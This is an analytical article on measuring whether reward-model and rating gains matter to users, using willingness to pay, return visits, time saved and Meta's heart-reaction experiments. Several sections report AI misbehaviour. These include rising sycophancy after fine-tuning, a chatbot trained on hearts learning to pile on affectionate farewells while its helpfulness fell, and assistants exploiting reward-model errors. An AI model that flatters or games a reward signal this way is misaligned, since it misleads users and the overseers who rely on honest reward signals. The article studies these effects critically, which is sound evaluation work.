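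The errors also affect the gains, because they occurred more often with the pooled model than with the others. Kirk and colleagues tried six ways of handling them. The gain from pooled fine-tuning was 2.3 points when they ignored the errors, 4.3 with their preferred adjustment, and 5.8 when they dropped every participant who had encountered an error. Against a threshold of 3.5 points, the lowest of these estimates is inconclusive and the highest exceeds it. The advantage of personalised over pooled fine-tuning shrinks from 4.0 points to 0.4 between those two estimates. Only the gain from personalised fine-tuning over the base model is stable, staying between 5.8 and 6.3 points.

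All these thresholds are for averages. The threshold for one person is higher because individual ratings and bids match less closely. After adjusting for the person, model and topic, individual ratings had a standard deviation of 21.8 points and bids had one of $1.52. If we treat these standard deviations as equivalent, 25 cents corresponds to 3.6 points, close to the figure for averages. But to predict one person's bid from their rating, we have to divide that figure by the correlation between ratings and bids, so if the correlation were 0.5, the threshold would be about 7 points. Kirk and colleagues have released their data, so anyone can calculate the actual correlation.

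### What people were rating and paying for

In Kirk and colleagues' study, the model a participant rated highest on a topic also got the highest bid in 72.3% of cases. No other pair of measures agreed so often. With four models, two random picks would match about a quarter of the time.

The high agreement between ratings and bids may be partly an effect of the format. Participants gave both on sliders, minutes apart, about the same conversations. Their ratings agreed slightly less often with their own rankings than with their bids (68.8% in trials without errors), even though rankings and ratings both measure preference directly. Some participants may have treated the bid as a second rating in dollars, which would make the anchor look better than it is.

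Behaviour agreed with stated preferences much less often, in about 30% to 39% of cases. The behaviours measured were which model participants wrote to first after the opening responses, and how much they wrote to each. This is a limited test, because participants had been told to talk to every model enough to form an opinion, and the conversations were short. Still, participants rated the pooled model more than 4 points higher than the base model but wrote no more to it.

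Part of the gain came from longer responses. The fine-tuned models' first responses averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for personalised prompting. Each extra 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being a participant's favourite by 1.57. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, pooled fine-tuning's advantage over the base model shrank considerably, while personalised fine-tuning kept a significant lead. Much of the penalty for personalised prompting also came from its short responses.

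Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic. An AI grader scored every conversation from 1 to 10 for flattery and undue agreement, and the fine-tuned models scored 0.50 higher than the other two. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. The 0.50-point increase would account for about 1.1 rating points, or 8 cents a week at the slope calculated above. By the same calculation, more specific responses would account for 2.2 points, and specificity is a better reason to prefer a model.

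Measuring willingness to pay does not correct for any of this. If people like longer or more flattering responses, they will probably both rate them higher and pay more for them, so the two measures will agree. Neither the slider nor the bid measures whether flattery serves people well in the longer run.

### What weakens payment as an anchor

People often say they would pay more than they really do. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combines 77 studies that measured this difference, called hypothetical bias. Asking people directly was more accurate than using indirect methods, such as inferring a value from their choices between products. Indirect methods overestimated by 10 percentage points more, according to *Quick but not dirty*, the Marketing Center's summary of the results.

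The effect on a threshold depends on the form of the bias. If everybody adds 50 cents to every bid, the differences between models stay the same, but if everybody doubles their bids, the differences double too. In the second case, the true slope would be 3.6 cents per point and the 25-cent threshold would be 6.9 points instead of 3.5, so even the result for personalised fine-tuning would be inconclusive. One result in PRISM-X resembles the first case. Participants bid about 50 cents less with each additional question they had answered correctly about the price in the practice examples, but adjusting for this left the differences between models unchanged to the cent. However, this result concerns people who misunderstood the procedure, and it cannot show what anyone would have done with real money.

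Real stakes do not guarantee a more precise measure. In Allu and Kagan's experiment, people who searched with the chat alone were clearly less satisfied with their event than people who used filters, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. They also valued it about $4 less, but that estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

Limits on the bids can also hide differences. Many of Allu and Kagan's participants would not have given up their ticket even for $50. People who had both filters and chat valued their event $4.44 more than people with only the chat, but the estimated difference was $7.72 without the limits. In PRISM-X the lower limit is probably the bigger problem, since the average bid was under $3 and 18.2% of bids were $0. Someone who would never pay for an assistant bids $0 for all four models, however differently they rate them. If all the zero bids came from such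 people, and their ratings differed between models as much as everyone else's, the slope among the remaining bids would be 8.8 cents per point and the 25-cent threshold would be 2.8 points. A company that sells subscriptions might prefer that threshold, but a public body that cares about non-paying users has no good way to value their ratings in money.

Income raises a similar difficulty. Suppose two people both rate a new model 10 points higher, but the richer one bids $1 more for it and the poorer one bids 20 cents more. The average is 60 cents, and the richer person's preference counts five times as much. In PRISM-X, after accounting for models, topics and errors, stable differences between people explain about 62% of the remaining variation in bids, but only 23% of the remaining variation in ratings. Each person bid on all four models, so comparing the models cancels out a person's habit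 of bidding high on everything, but not a habit of spreading bids further apart. Dividing each bid by the person's own average would reduce the problem, but the result would no longer be in dollars.

An average also combines people who want different things. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates from users' choices that 16% of them give no weight to a response's judged accuracy, while a quarter weigh it at least 1.6 times as heavily as the average user does. Some people will therefore pay nothing for a new model's gain if it comes from accuracy.

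Bids also depend on what else is available. Somebody might get $10 worth of help a week from a model but bid nothing because a free assistant is almost as good. A bid measures the model's advantage over the alternative, so it can fall when the alternative improves, even if the model's responses and their ratings stay the same. This is a serious concern for chat assistants because most people use them for free. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 US users and found that 32% of ChatGPT users and 18% of Gemini users had a paid plan, including plans provided by an employer or school.

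People who do pay have a familiar price in mind. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) describes an experiment in which US participants chose between versions of ChatGPT modelled on what companies already offered: a limited free version, one with advertisements, and a subscription at $20 a month. That is $4.62 a week, near the middle of the PRISM-X slider, and the PRISM-X instructions mentioned ChatGPT as an example of a paid service. Some PRISM-X participants may have started from that price and adjusted it for each model, which could distort the overall level of bids and make the differences between them too small.

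### Asking people to choose between plans

A choice experiment is an alternative to asking for bids. Zou showed each participant six pairs of imaginary assistant plans, and the participant chose one plan from each pair or neither. The plans varied at random in monthly price and in three features: whether employees could read conversations, whether the company used them for training, and whether answers contained sponsored content. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature and each dollar changes the chance that people choose a plan. Preventing employees from reading conversations raised that chance by about 11.6 percentage points, and each extra dollar lowered it by about one point. Dividing the first effect by the second, before rounding, gives a value of $11.20 a month for keeping conversations from employees.

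By the same method, people valued the absence of sponsored answers at $6.46 a month and a promise not to train on their conversations at $2.97. The 43 cents a week for personalised fine-tuning comes to $1.86 a month, less than any of the three. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked different people different questions, but it suggests the gain is modest compared with other things users care about.

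These are stated preferences too. Only 18% of Zou's participants had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, which may explain some of the gap between what they said they would pay for and what they had paid for. Zou also excluded responses that chose neither plan when estimating the values, so the values describe people who would take one of the plans on offer.

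Zou did not vary the quality of the answers, but a team could. Participants would see two plans at random prices, one with sample responses from the old model and the other with sample responses from the new model, and would rate the responses separately. The team could then estimate what a rating point is worth without asking anyone to name an amount. It would have to weigh this advantage against the larger overestimate of willingness to pay that Schmidt and Bijmolt found for indirect methods.

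### Having an assistant and having a better one

Research on what AI assistants are worth reports much larger amounts. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked US users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a randomly chosen payment between $1 and $500. In March 2026 the average user would have required $124.50. Half would have accepted about $11, so a minority of users with very high valuations accounts for most of the average. Multiplied by 115 million users, the average gives $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people receive beyond what they pay. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's update, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the estimate at $183 billion for July 2026.

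Valuing a new model at some fraction of $124.50 a month, or almost $29 a week, would be a mistake, because that figure came from asking people about losing every assistant at once. Someone who turns down a new model keeps the old one and all the competing assistants. People also tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuations between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which would be surprising if the figure mainly reflected the quality of a particular model's responses.

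Changes over time are no easier to interpret. The average valuation rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues link this rise to better models. But people may also have found more uses for the same abilities. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026, and the total grew only because more people used AI.

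In an OpenAI survey reported in *LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026), people imagined a perfect digital assistant and stated the most they would have paid in 2025 for its help with activities such as managing their finances or looking for a job. Of the 3,837 people who completed the survey, the researchers kept the 1,826 who passed all five checks of understanding and attention. They used the answers to decide which tasks to include in a test of AI models.

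Yang and colleagues compared the valuations with outside measures of each activity's importance, including household spending, the wages of people who do similar work for a living, and how people feel during the activity. They report an R² of about 0.4, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63. This is some evidence that people's answers about payment relate to something real. They also give reasons not to expect a closer match, such as that managing one's finances can have large consequences while costing little. However, because the comparison is between activities, it shows that people would pay more for help with some tasks than with others, but not whether they can put a price on the difference between two similar responses.

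The amounts also depend heavily on the question. The average valuations in *LifeVal* add up to about $6,400 a year per person across all activities, or $122 a week, roughly 40 times the average bid in PRISM-X. Some of that gap is expected, because *LifeVal* asked about a perfect assistant that completes tasks, which is worth more than the small chat model in PRISM-X. But the sum may also overstate what people would pay, because each person valued up to 30 activities one at a time, and someone who would pay $50 for help with taxes and $50 for help with shopping might not pay $100 for both. A question about the value of a reward-model gain has to specify the two models that people are choosing between.

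## Anchors from what users report and what they do

Besides paying for an assistant they prefer, people come back to it, follow its advice and finish their work sooner. A team can learn about this behaviour by asking users or reading the product's logs.

### Asking what people did or plan to do

A question about whether people would return to the assistant should name an occasion and the alternatives: "The next time you have a task like this, what will you use: this assistant, another assistant, a search engine or none of these?" "Would you use it again?" is vaguer and makes it easy to say yes out of politeness. If, for example, 55 in 100 people who rate a response 60 on the slider choose the assistant, and 67 in 100 of those who rate it 70 do, each extra rating point corresponds to an average of 1.2 more people per 100 choosing it.

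A budget can set the cut-point. A company with 10,000 trial users earns $5 a month from each one who returns, and the new model would cost it an extra $3,000 a month. To cover that, it needs 600 more returning users, or 6 per 100, which corresponds to a threshold of 5 rating points. This assumes that everyone who says they will return does. If only half do, the company needs 12 more per 100 to say they will return, and the threshold doubles to 10 points. People may also plan to return for a poor reason, such as the assistant flattering them.

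Users can be asked a week or so later, "Did you do what the assistant suggested?", with answers from "all of it" to "none of it" and an option for those who have not had the chance. A debt charity might set its cut-point at 3 more clients in 100 who call their creditors before missing a payment. Logs are less useful for measuring this because conversations often leave it unclear whether the user followed the advice, as Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs as Oracles*, a study of how people bring personal questions to AI.

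Following advice is an improvement only if the advice is good. The charity already knows that the call is worth making. But when people ask whether to leave a job or a partner, there is no agreed right answer, and Cheng and colleagues see no clear line between sensible use and overreliance. For these questions, an increase in how many people follow the assistant's advice is not in itself a gain.

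For the third question, "How many minutes did the assistant save you?", the cut-point could be 5 minutes a week. A team might prefer to count the users who save at least that much, because an average may describe few of them. According to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), generative AI reduced its users' working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of those users saved almost nothing, while some reported savings of more than 20% and a few said they lost time.

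Saving time on a task is also worth less if the task hardly mattered. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, surveyed 349 technical workers about using AI. The median worker reported being three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times. One of these questions asked how long it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but isn't important to the project.

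Errors can cancel the savings too. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who checks AI output for mistakes. A worker who trusts the AI too much, by a factor of m, stops checking too early, looks faster, and loses

κ × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes

once the missed errors count as lost time. Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Suppose κ is 10 minutes and the worker thinks the AI makes half as many errors as it does, so m is 2. The worker saves 10 × ln 2 = 6.9 minutes of checking but lets through errors that cost another 10 minutes, a net loss of 3.1. Someone who answered the time question straight after the task would report only the saving.

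### How developers misjudged the time they saved

The best-known test of such reports is a METR trial from early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

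Before the tasks, the developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated the cut at 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, so an anchor based on the developers' estimates would have had the wrong sign.

Yet the measured times also came from the developers, who wrote down how long they had spent on each task. Becker and colleagues checked these reports against screen recordings of the same tasks and found a slowdown of 24% from the reports and 25% from the recordings. So the developers reported accurately how long a task took, but were bad at judging how long it would have taken under the other condition, which they never saw. A team should therefore ask only for the time each task took, assign the models at random, and calculate the difference itself.

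This result may be less of a problem for comparisons between two AI models, because the error cancels out if people overestimate the savings from both by the same number of minutes. The trial compared AI with no AI, so it provides no evidence on whether that happens.

The speeds from the first trial are now out of date. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic models that newer ones have long since replaced. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, which began in August 2025. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

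The researchers believe these figures understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take AI 2 hours and him 20.

Comparing two AI models removes this obstacle, because nobody has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and spent eight hours making the same training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, making them 1.8 times as fast. If participants in such an experiment also rated the model's responses, researchers could relate rating points to hours without asking anyone to guess.

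### Where reports and logs agree

People seem to report fairly accurately whether they used AI at all. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a randomised study of students, permission to use AI raised the share who used it by 60.9 percentage points according to the students and by 65.9 according to their ChatGPT logs. The students were less accurate about what they used it for, and mentioned drafting and editing less often than these uses appeared in the logs.

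The gap was wider for personal questions. Cheng and colleagues asked 52 people to rank roles, such as making a decision for them or helping them weigh one up, by how often they used AI in them. The participants then submitted their chat histories, about 140,000 messages, and an AI classifier sorted these into the same roles. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Having the AI make the decision came third in people's rankings but first in the logs. Errors by the classifier may account for part of the mismatch, although 92% of participants agreed that its report on them was accurate.

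Reports of time saved are less reliable, and not only among developers. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 clinicians who used an AI tool that drafts notes from their conversations with patients. The number who said they spent at least eight hours a week on notes outside clinic hours fell from 25 before the pilot to 6 afterwards. The record system logged a much smaller drop in after-hours work, from 27.5 to 23.9 minutes a day, which was not statistically significant. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the survey covered all the clinicians and the logs covered only frequent users of the tool. But frequent users should have saved the most time, so it is harder to attribute the small logged drop to this difference in coverage.

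The more serious problem for an anchor is that people who report larger savings may not have saved more time. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 252 physicians, 86.5% of whom thought a similar tool had reduced their documentation time. Overall, these perceptions were not associated with the measured changes. If everyone reported twice their true savings, a team could halve the reported minutes and still calculate a threshold, but no such correction is possible if the reports are unrelated to the true savings.

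Two reports from the same people can also lead to different conclusions. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of 2,898 engineers were satisfied with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but about 60% said it had saved them less than an hour. They may have valued it for making the work less tedious. Whether a team declares a success could therefore depend on whether its anchor is satisfaction or time saved.

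Logs of what users do are not always a better measure than surveys of what they report. In the survey in *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of developers said they felt more productive with AI tools. The logs showed that typing rose by 587 characters a month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. The extra typing could mean more finished work, which would support the survey, or just longer code.

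### A reward model for heart reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press on a response and add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it to train the chatbot.

The researchers trained this reward model on single responses instead of pairs, labeling each response 1 if a user had added a heart and 0 if not. The model's score is a probability p, and the training penalty is −ln p for a response with a heart and −ln(1 − p) for one without. About one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so the researchers raised the share to one in ten among their million training examples. The finished model scores a random response with a heart higher than a random response without a heart 85% of the time.

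Han and colleagues then tested whether the model could predict how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. They had ten versions answer the same 10,000 prompts. Meta had already tried all ten in A/B tests, and none had been trained to earn hearts. The correlation between the model's average score for a version and the change in how often real users gave hearts was 0.95. With only ten versions, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.80 to 0.99, but even a correlation of 0.80 would make the score useful for forecasting.

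However, it predicts only hearts. A correlation has no units, so 0.95 doesn't measure how much a response helped the user. It would be the same whether users gave hearts because a response saved them an hour or because they were being polite.

### From hearts to return visits

For their main experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot, all using one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The heart model had no weight in the baseline, a small weight in the second version and a larger one in the third. Meta then randomly assigned each user to one version. The rate of hearts was 9.7% higher than the baseline with the small weight and 28% higher with the larger one.

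With the baseline, 0.1% of messages earned a heart, or about 1,000 per million, compared with 1,097 for the second version and 1,280 for the third. The 28% gain, a rise of 0.028 percentage points, is far too large to be chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain because the researchers treated every message as independent. If each user sent five messages and the correlation between reactions from the same user was 0.05, the interval for the smaller gain would include zero.

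The same paper provides an anchor for how much a heart might matter. Before choosing hearts as their signal, Han and colleagues checked whether new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active between 8 and 14 days later. They used logistic regression, adjusting for several differences between users, including how many prompts they sent on the first day. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of returning, where the odds are the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up reactions and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down reactions.

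In a logistic regression, the logarithm of the odds changes in proportion to the predictor. For a rise of Δ percentage points in the heart rate, the odds are multiplied by

1.08^(Δ/10).

With Δ = 0.028, this is 1.0002, so the odds of returning rise by about 0.02%. The last column of the table converts the change in odds into additional returning users, assuming that half of new users would return anyway. At any other return rate, the numbers for the two chatbots would be smaller.

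| Rise in the heart rate | Rise in the odds of returning | Extra returning users per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0097 points (small weight, 9.7% more hearts) | 0.007% | 19 |
| 0.028 points (large weight, 28% more hearts) | 0.02% | 54 |
| 1.3 points | 1% | about 2,500 |
| 10 points | 8% | about 19,000 |

If the cut-point were a 1% rise in the odds, the threshold would be 1.3 percentage points. The heart rate would have to rise 14-fold, from 0.1% to 1.4%. The 28% gain is about a fiftieth of that increase. It looks large because the baseline is very small.

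This calculation uses the regression well beyond its purpose, which was to choose between signals. The regression is observational, and people who already like the chatbot probably give more hearts and also return more often. If so, persuading someone to add a heart would not bring them back, and even 0.02% would be too high.

The regression also uses each new user's share of hearts on the first day, whereas the A/B test measured the rate across all messages. And the regression's estimate is for a difference of 10 points, several hundred times larger than the gain. This difference in size may not affect the result much, because a few users could account for the whole gain. Suppose a million messages come from 100,000 new users who send ten each. The 280 extra hearts could then come from 280 users who each give one more, which raises each of their shares by 10 points. If their odds of returning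 rise by 8% and nobody else's change, the average rise across all 100,000 users is again about 0.02%.

But the more cheerful version could also make thousands of users who never press the heart more or less likely to return. The regression doesn't capture this effect, so the true change in return visits could be much larger than 0.02%, or negative. Meta could find out by measuring return visits in the A/B test itself. With results from the ten earlier tests as well, it could calculate a surrogate threshold effect for hearts.

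### What the chatbot learned to do for hearts

People often add a heart as they finish a conversation, and Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot learned to use the word more, from 0.72% of its messages in the baseline to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the large one, often in phrases such as "bye, sending love!" When one user typed gibberish, the version with the large weight said an affectionate goodbye, and did so again after each further message.

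These farewells explain little of the 28% gain. About 2 in every 100 messages gained a "bye". If adding one doubled a message's chance of a heart, the overall rate of hearts would rise by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the change in tone, since the responses became more positive and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so training a chatbot on its scores did little to reward accuracy.

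But the average score from the helpfulness model fell from 1.53 in the baseline to 1.46 with the small weight and 1.28 with the large one. Han and colleagues describe these as losses of 4% and 16%, but only the differences between reward scores are meaningful, not their ratios. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the drop of 0.07 suggests that annotators would prefer the baseline about 52% of the time, and the drop of 0.25 about 56%, though these figures come from a reward model's predictions rather than human ratings.

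Unsafe responses rose from 11.4% of the safety test prompts to 12.8% with the small weight and 12.7% with the large one, while wrongful refusals became slightly less common. A team that looked only at hearts would have released the version with the most hearts, even though, on these figures, it would probably lose to the baseline in a side-by-side comparison of helpfulness.

### What a return visit can mean

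Return visits seem a better anchor than hearts because coming back takes more effort than pressing a button. But people also return for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the responses.

One reason is habit. After seeing an analysis of their own chat histories, 23 of the 52 participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues said they used AI more than they would like, and 4 said they used it less than they would like. Those 23 people's return visits overstate how much they value the assistant. In METR's first trial, 69% of developers kept using Cursor afterwards, although AI had slowed the group down. Becker and colleagues think it unlikely that developers kept using it only because they misjudged its effect on their speed, and some developers said that working with AI took less effort. A team that knew only that 69% kept using the tool could not tell whether it saved time,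 made the work more pleasant, or had become a habit.

Some users also stay because leaving is inconvenient. Their old conversations are in one product, or their employer pays for it. They may keep returning whether an update improves the product or makes it worse. If most users are like this, even a valuable improvement will hardly change the return rate, and a threshold calculated from return visits will be much too high.

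Novelty has the opposite effect. People try a new version out of curiosity, so return visits rise at first whether or not the responses are better. Meta's measure, which stops 14 days after a user's first active day, may include some of this early interest. A team can keep a random group of users on the old version for several months and check whether the difference in return visits lasts.

A good response can even reduce return visits. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a broken spreadsheet. The old model solves the problem for 500 of them, and half of the other 500 come back, which makes 250 return visits. The new model solves it for 800, and half of the other 200 come back, which makes 100. Return visits fall by 60% because the new model is better. The team could avoid mistaking this drop for a decline in quality by counting visits about a new problem separately from visits about the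 old one.

Conversation length is ambiguous in the same way. Both of Meta's heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions (such as "How can I help you further?") as the baseline. That alone could shorten conversations, whether or not users found the questions useful, and an assistant that ended every response with a question could lengthen them. People use Meta's AI characters largely for company, so a long conversation is at least close to what they want. But when someone needs help fixing a spreadsheet, a long conversation probably means that the first answer did not work.

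Users' behaviour can also conflict with their ratings, as it did in most cases in PRISM-X. When that happens, the team needs to know why users came back or kept typing before it decides which measure to believe. It could ask a small random sample of them at the time, with a question such as "Did the last answer solve your problem?" People report what has just happened better than what would have happened otherwise.

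## Whether reward-model gains exceed the threshold

When a company trains an assistant with a reward model, the first result it sees is usually how often the reward model scores the new version's responses above the old version's. To learn whether that gain matters to users, the team has to find out how much of it shows up in human ratings, and then what the gain in ratings is worth on an anchor such as money or return visits. Meta has published figures on both from its CharacterFlywheel project.

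### How much of the gain human raters see

Before the public launch in July 2024, Nie and colleagues compared each new version with its predecessor in two ways. Human annotators chatted with an AI character and, at each turn, chose between the two versions' responses. The software picked one of the two at random to continue the conversation, so that neither version alone determined its direction. Separately, the reward model scored both versions' responses to the same prompts.

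| Version | Win rate, annotators | Win rate, reward model | Elo gain, annotators | Elo gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 51.3% | 53.6% | 9 | 25 |
| V3 | 50.4% | 56.5% | 3 | 45 |
| V4 | 50.2% | 57.4% | 1 | 52 |
| V5 | 52.0% | 57.6% | 14 | 53 |
| V6 | 51.3% | 56.2% | 9 | 43 |
| V7 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 17 | 45 |
| Average | 51.3% | 56.3% | 9 | 44 |

In Elo points, the human gain is about a fifth of the reward model's. Overfitting could explain this, but so could ordinary disagreement between the reward model and the annotators. Suppose annotators choose the response with the higher reward score with probability a, whichever version wrote it. If the new version's win rate is w according to the reward model, its expected win rate with annotators is

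0.5 + (2a − 1) × (w − 0.5)

With a = 0.6 and w = 0.563, this gives 51.3%, the average in the table. An agreement rate of 60% is realistic. A reward model that Meta trained in September 2024 matched the annotators' choice in 60.8% of the newest comparisons from live chats, and one from December matched it in 66.9%. So the whole loss could occur without overfitting. If the assistant learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, agreement will be lowest where the new version scores higher, and human ratings will show even less of the gain.

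Part of the loss may also come from the annotators. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of responses. A trained reward model agreed with one randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time, but with all three on 71% of the pairs where they were unanimous. Some of this difference arises because unanimous pairs are easier to judge. But careless or idiosyncratic choices also pull a win rate towards 50%, so the true win rate in human ratings may be somewhat higher than the measured 51.3%.

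Dividing every reward-model gain by five would still be a mistake, because the win rates from the reward model and from annotators were almost uncorrelated across the six versions. The correlation was −0.04, though with so few versions the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.8. V4, for example, had one of the highest win rates with the reward model and the lowest with annotators. Meta could tell from the reward model that each version was probably a little better than the last, but not which updates had improved it most.

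The annotators also compared each version with GPT-4o, which provides a check on these figures. V2 won 38.5% of those comparisons and V7 won 46.2%, a rise of 55 Elo points. The gains in human ratings from the five updates, V3 to V7, add up to 45 points, which is fairly close to 55, but the reward model's gains add up to 239. A model that started at 38.5% and gained 239 points would have beaten GPT-4o about 71% of the time.

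AI judges, which many teams use in place of human raters, can also exaggerate a gain. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) had a language model rewrite hard-to-read code, then compared ratings of the code before and after. On a five-point usefulness scale, an AI judge's ratings rose by 3.45 points, 2.8 times the 1.25-point rise in a human rater's. Both nearly always preferred the rewritten code. They disagreed mainly about the original, which the human rated 3.00 and the judge 1.30.

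The ratio of 2.8 is only an illustration, because it comes from one person who had no experience with such code and rated 20 pairs. The ratio also changed with the question, from 1.1 for the usefulness of comments to 2.8 for overall usefulness. A team therefore cannot measure once how much an AI judge exaggerates differences and correct every later result by the same factor. Asjad recommends checking whether judges agree with people on the size of a difference as well as on the ranking.

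Benchmarks for reward models measure human ratings even less directly. In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues made an early attempt to relate the two. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 preferences from Chatbot Arena, covering responses from 20 models, and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses each. They also correlated benchmark results with the performance of assistants trained using human feedback. Such correlations can help a developer decide which benchmark to trust when choosing a reward model. To predict how many rating points a more accurate reward model will add, the developer would need the slope of that relation, and the relation may not hold for other assistants. In the HelpSteer3 experiments, for example, the reward model with the higher benchmark accuracy produced the assistant with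 the lower score.

### Finding the score difference that people agree with

Researchers in machine translation have a method for this conversion. They score translations with automatic metrics whose scales differ, so a one-point gain can be large on one metric and negligible on another. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) examines how far apart two translation systems' scores on a metric must be before people agree about which system is better.

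They had 6,530 pairs of systems that people had also compared. For each size of difference in metric score, they took the 300 pairs with the closest differences and counted how often people preferred the higher-scoring system. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these percentages and read off the difference needed for each level of agreement. The table gives the results for BLEU, an old metric based on matching sequences of words, and CometKiwi, a newer one that uses a trained model.

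| Agreement with people | BLEU difference | CometKiwi difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 0.53 |
| 90% | never reached | 0.85 |

These differences stay roughly the same as the team adds test sentences, whereas a p-value would shrink. But they depend on which systems the team compares. People agreed with a 2-point BLEU gain about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but about 55% of the time, hardly better than chance, when different teams had built the two systems.

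For reward models, the pairs would be versions of an assistant, and the metric difference would be the reward model's win rate or the gap in average score. Meta's six comparisons before launch could be the first entries. The annotators' win rate and the reward model's were both above 50% in all six, so the two agreed every time. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 54% to 100%. A single bin of 300 pairs would take more than a million human judgements if each pair got the 4,200 that Lee's rule requires for a 52.5% win rate. A company could use fewer by fitting the curve to all its pairs at once.

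The collection would have to include versions the company had trained on the same reward model. Scores for other versions are probably more trustworthy, because nothing has pushed those versions towards the reward model's mistakes, so a curve based only on those versions would make the company too confident about its next update.

Even a perfect curve would show only the difference at which people agree on the winner. Kocmi and colleagues did not ask whether the better translation was better by enough to matter. A team could adapt the method by calculating, for each size of reward-model gain, the share of updates whose gain in human ratings exceeded the team's threshold. It could then report, for example, that four in five updates with a given reward-model gain had produced a meaningful gain in human ratings.

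### Meta's A/B tests

After the launch, Meta switched from side-by-side human comparisons to A/B tests for evaluating new versions. Each test lasted seven days, usually with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active. Engagement depth is the total engagement per user, counting only users who engaged at all. The reward-model win rates below are for prompts from real users, with 95% intervals in brackets.

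| Version | Win rate, reward model | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | −0.4% (−1.7 to 1.0) | +3.5% (−0.8 to 8.0) |
| V9 | 53.6% | +1.7% (0.7 to 2.8) | +1.4% (−3.0 to 6.0) |
| V10 | 63.7% | +2.1% (0.9 to 3.3) | +3.8% (0.4 to 7.3) |
| V11 | 66.5% | +4.5% (3.5 to 5.5) | +18.2% (15.8 to 20.7) |
| V12 | 70.7% | +0.05% (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) |
| V13 | 58.8% | +2.1% (1.6 to 2.7) | +19.4% (17.2 to 21.7) |
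| V14 | 68.1% | +8.8% (6.5 to 11.2) | +11.2% (7.4 to 15.2) |
| V15 | 55.7% | +0.4% (−0.1 to 0.9) | +5.0% (4.0 to 6.0) |

Six of the eight versions improved on both measures, but only four (V10, V11, V13 and V14) were significantly better on both. Nie and colleagues count seven improvements, though by their own figures V8's breadth fell slightly. Some of the effects are large. If the average user had been active two days a week, a breadth gain of 8.8% would mean about one more active day every six weeks. A depth gain of 19.4% would turn 50 messages a week into about 60.

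If a new version increases breadth by attracting people who write only a little, depth (the average per engaged user) falls even though nobody writes less than before. That can't explain the loss with V12, because its breadth hardly changed.

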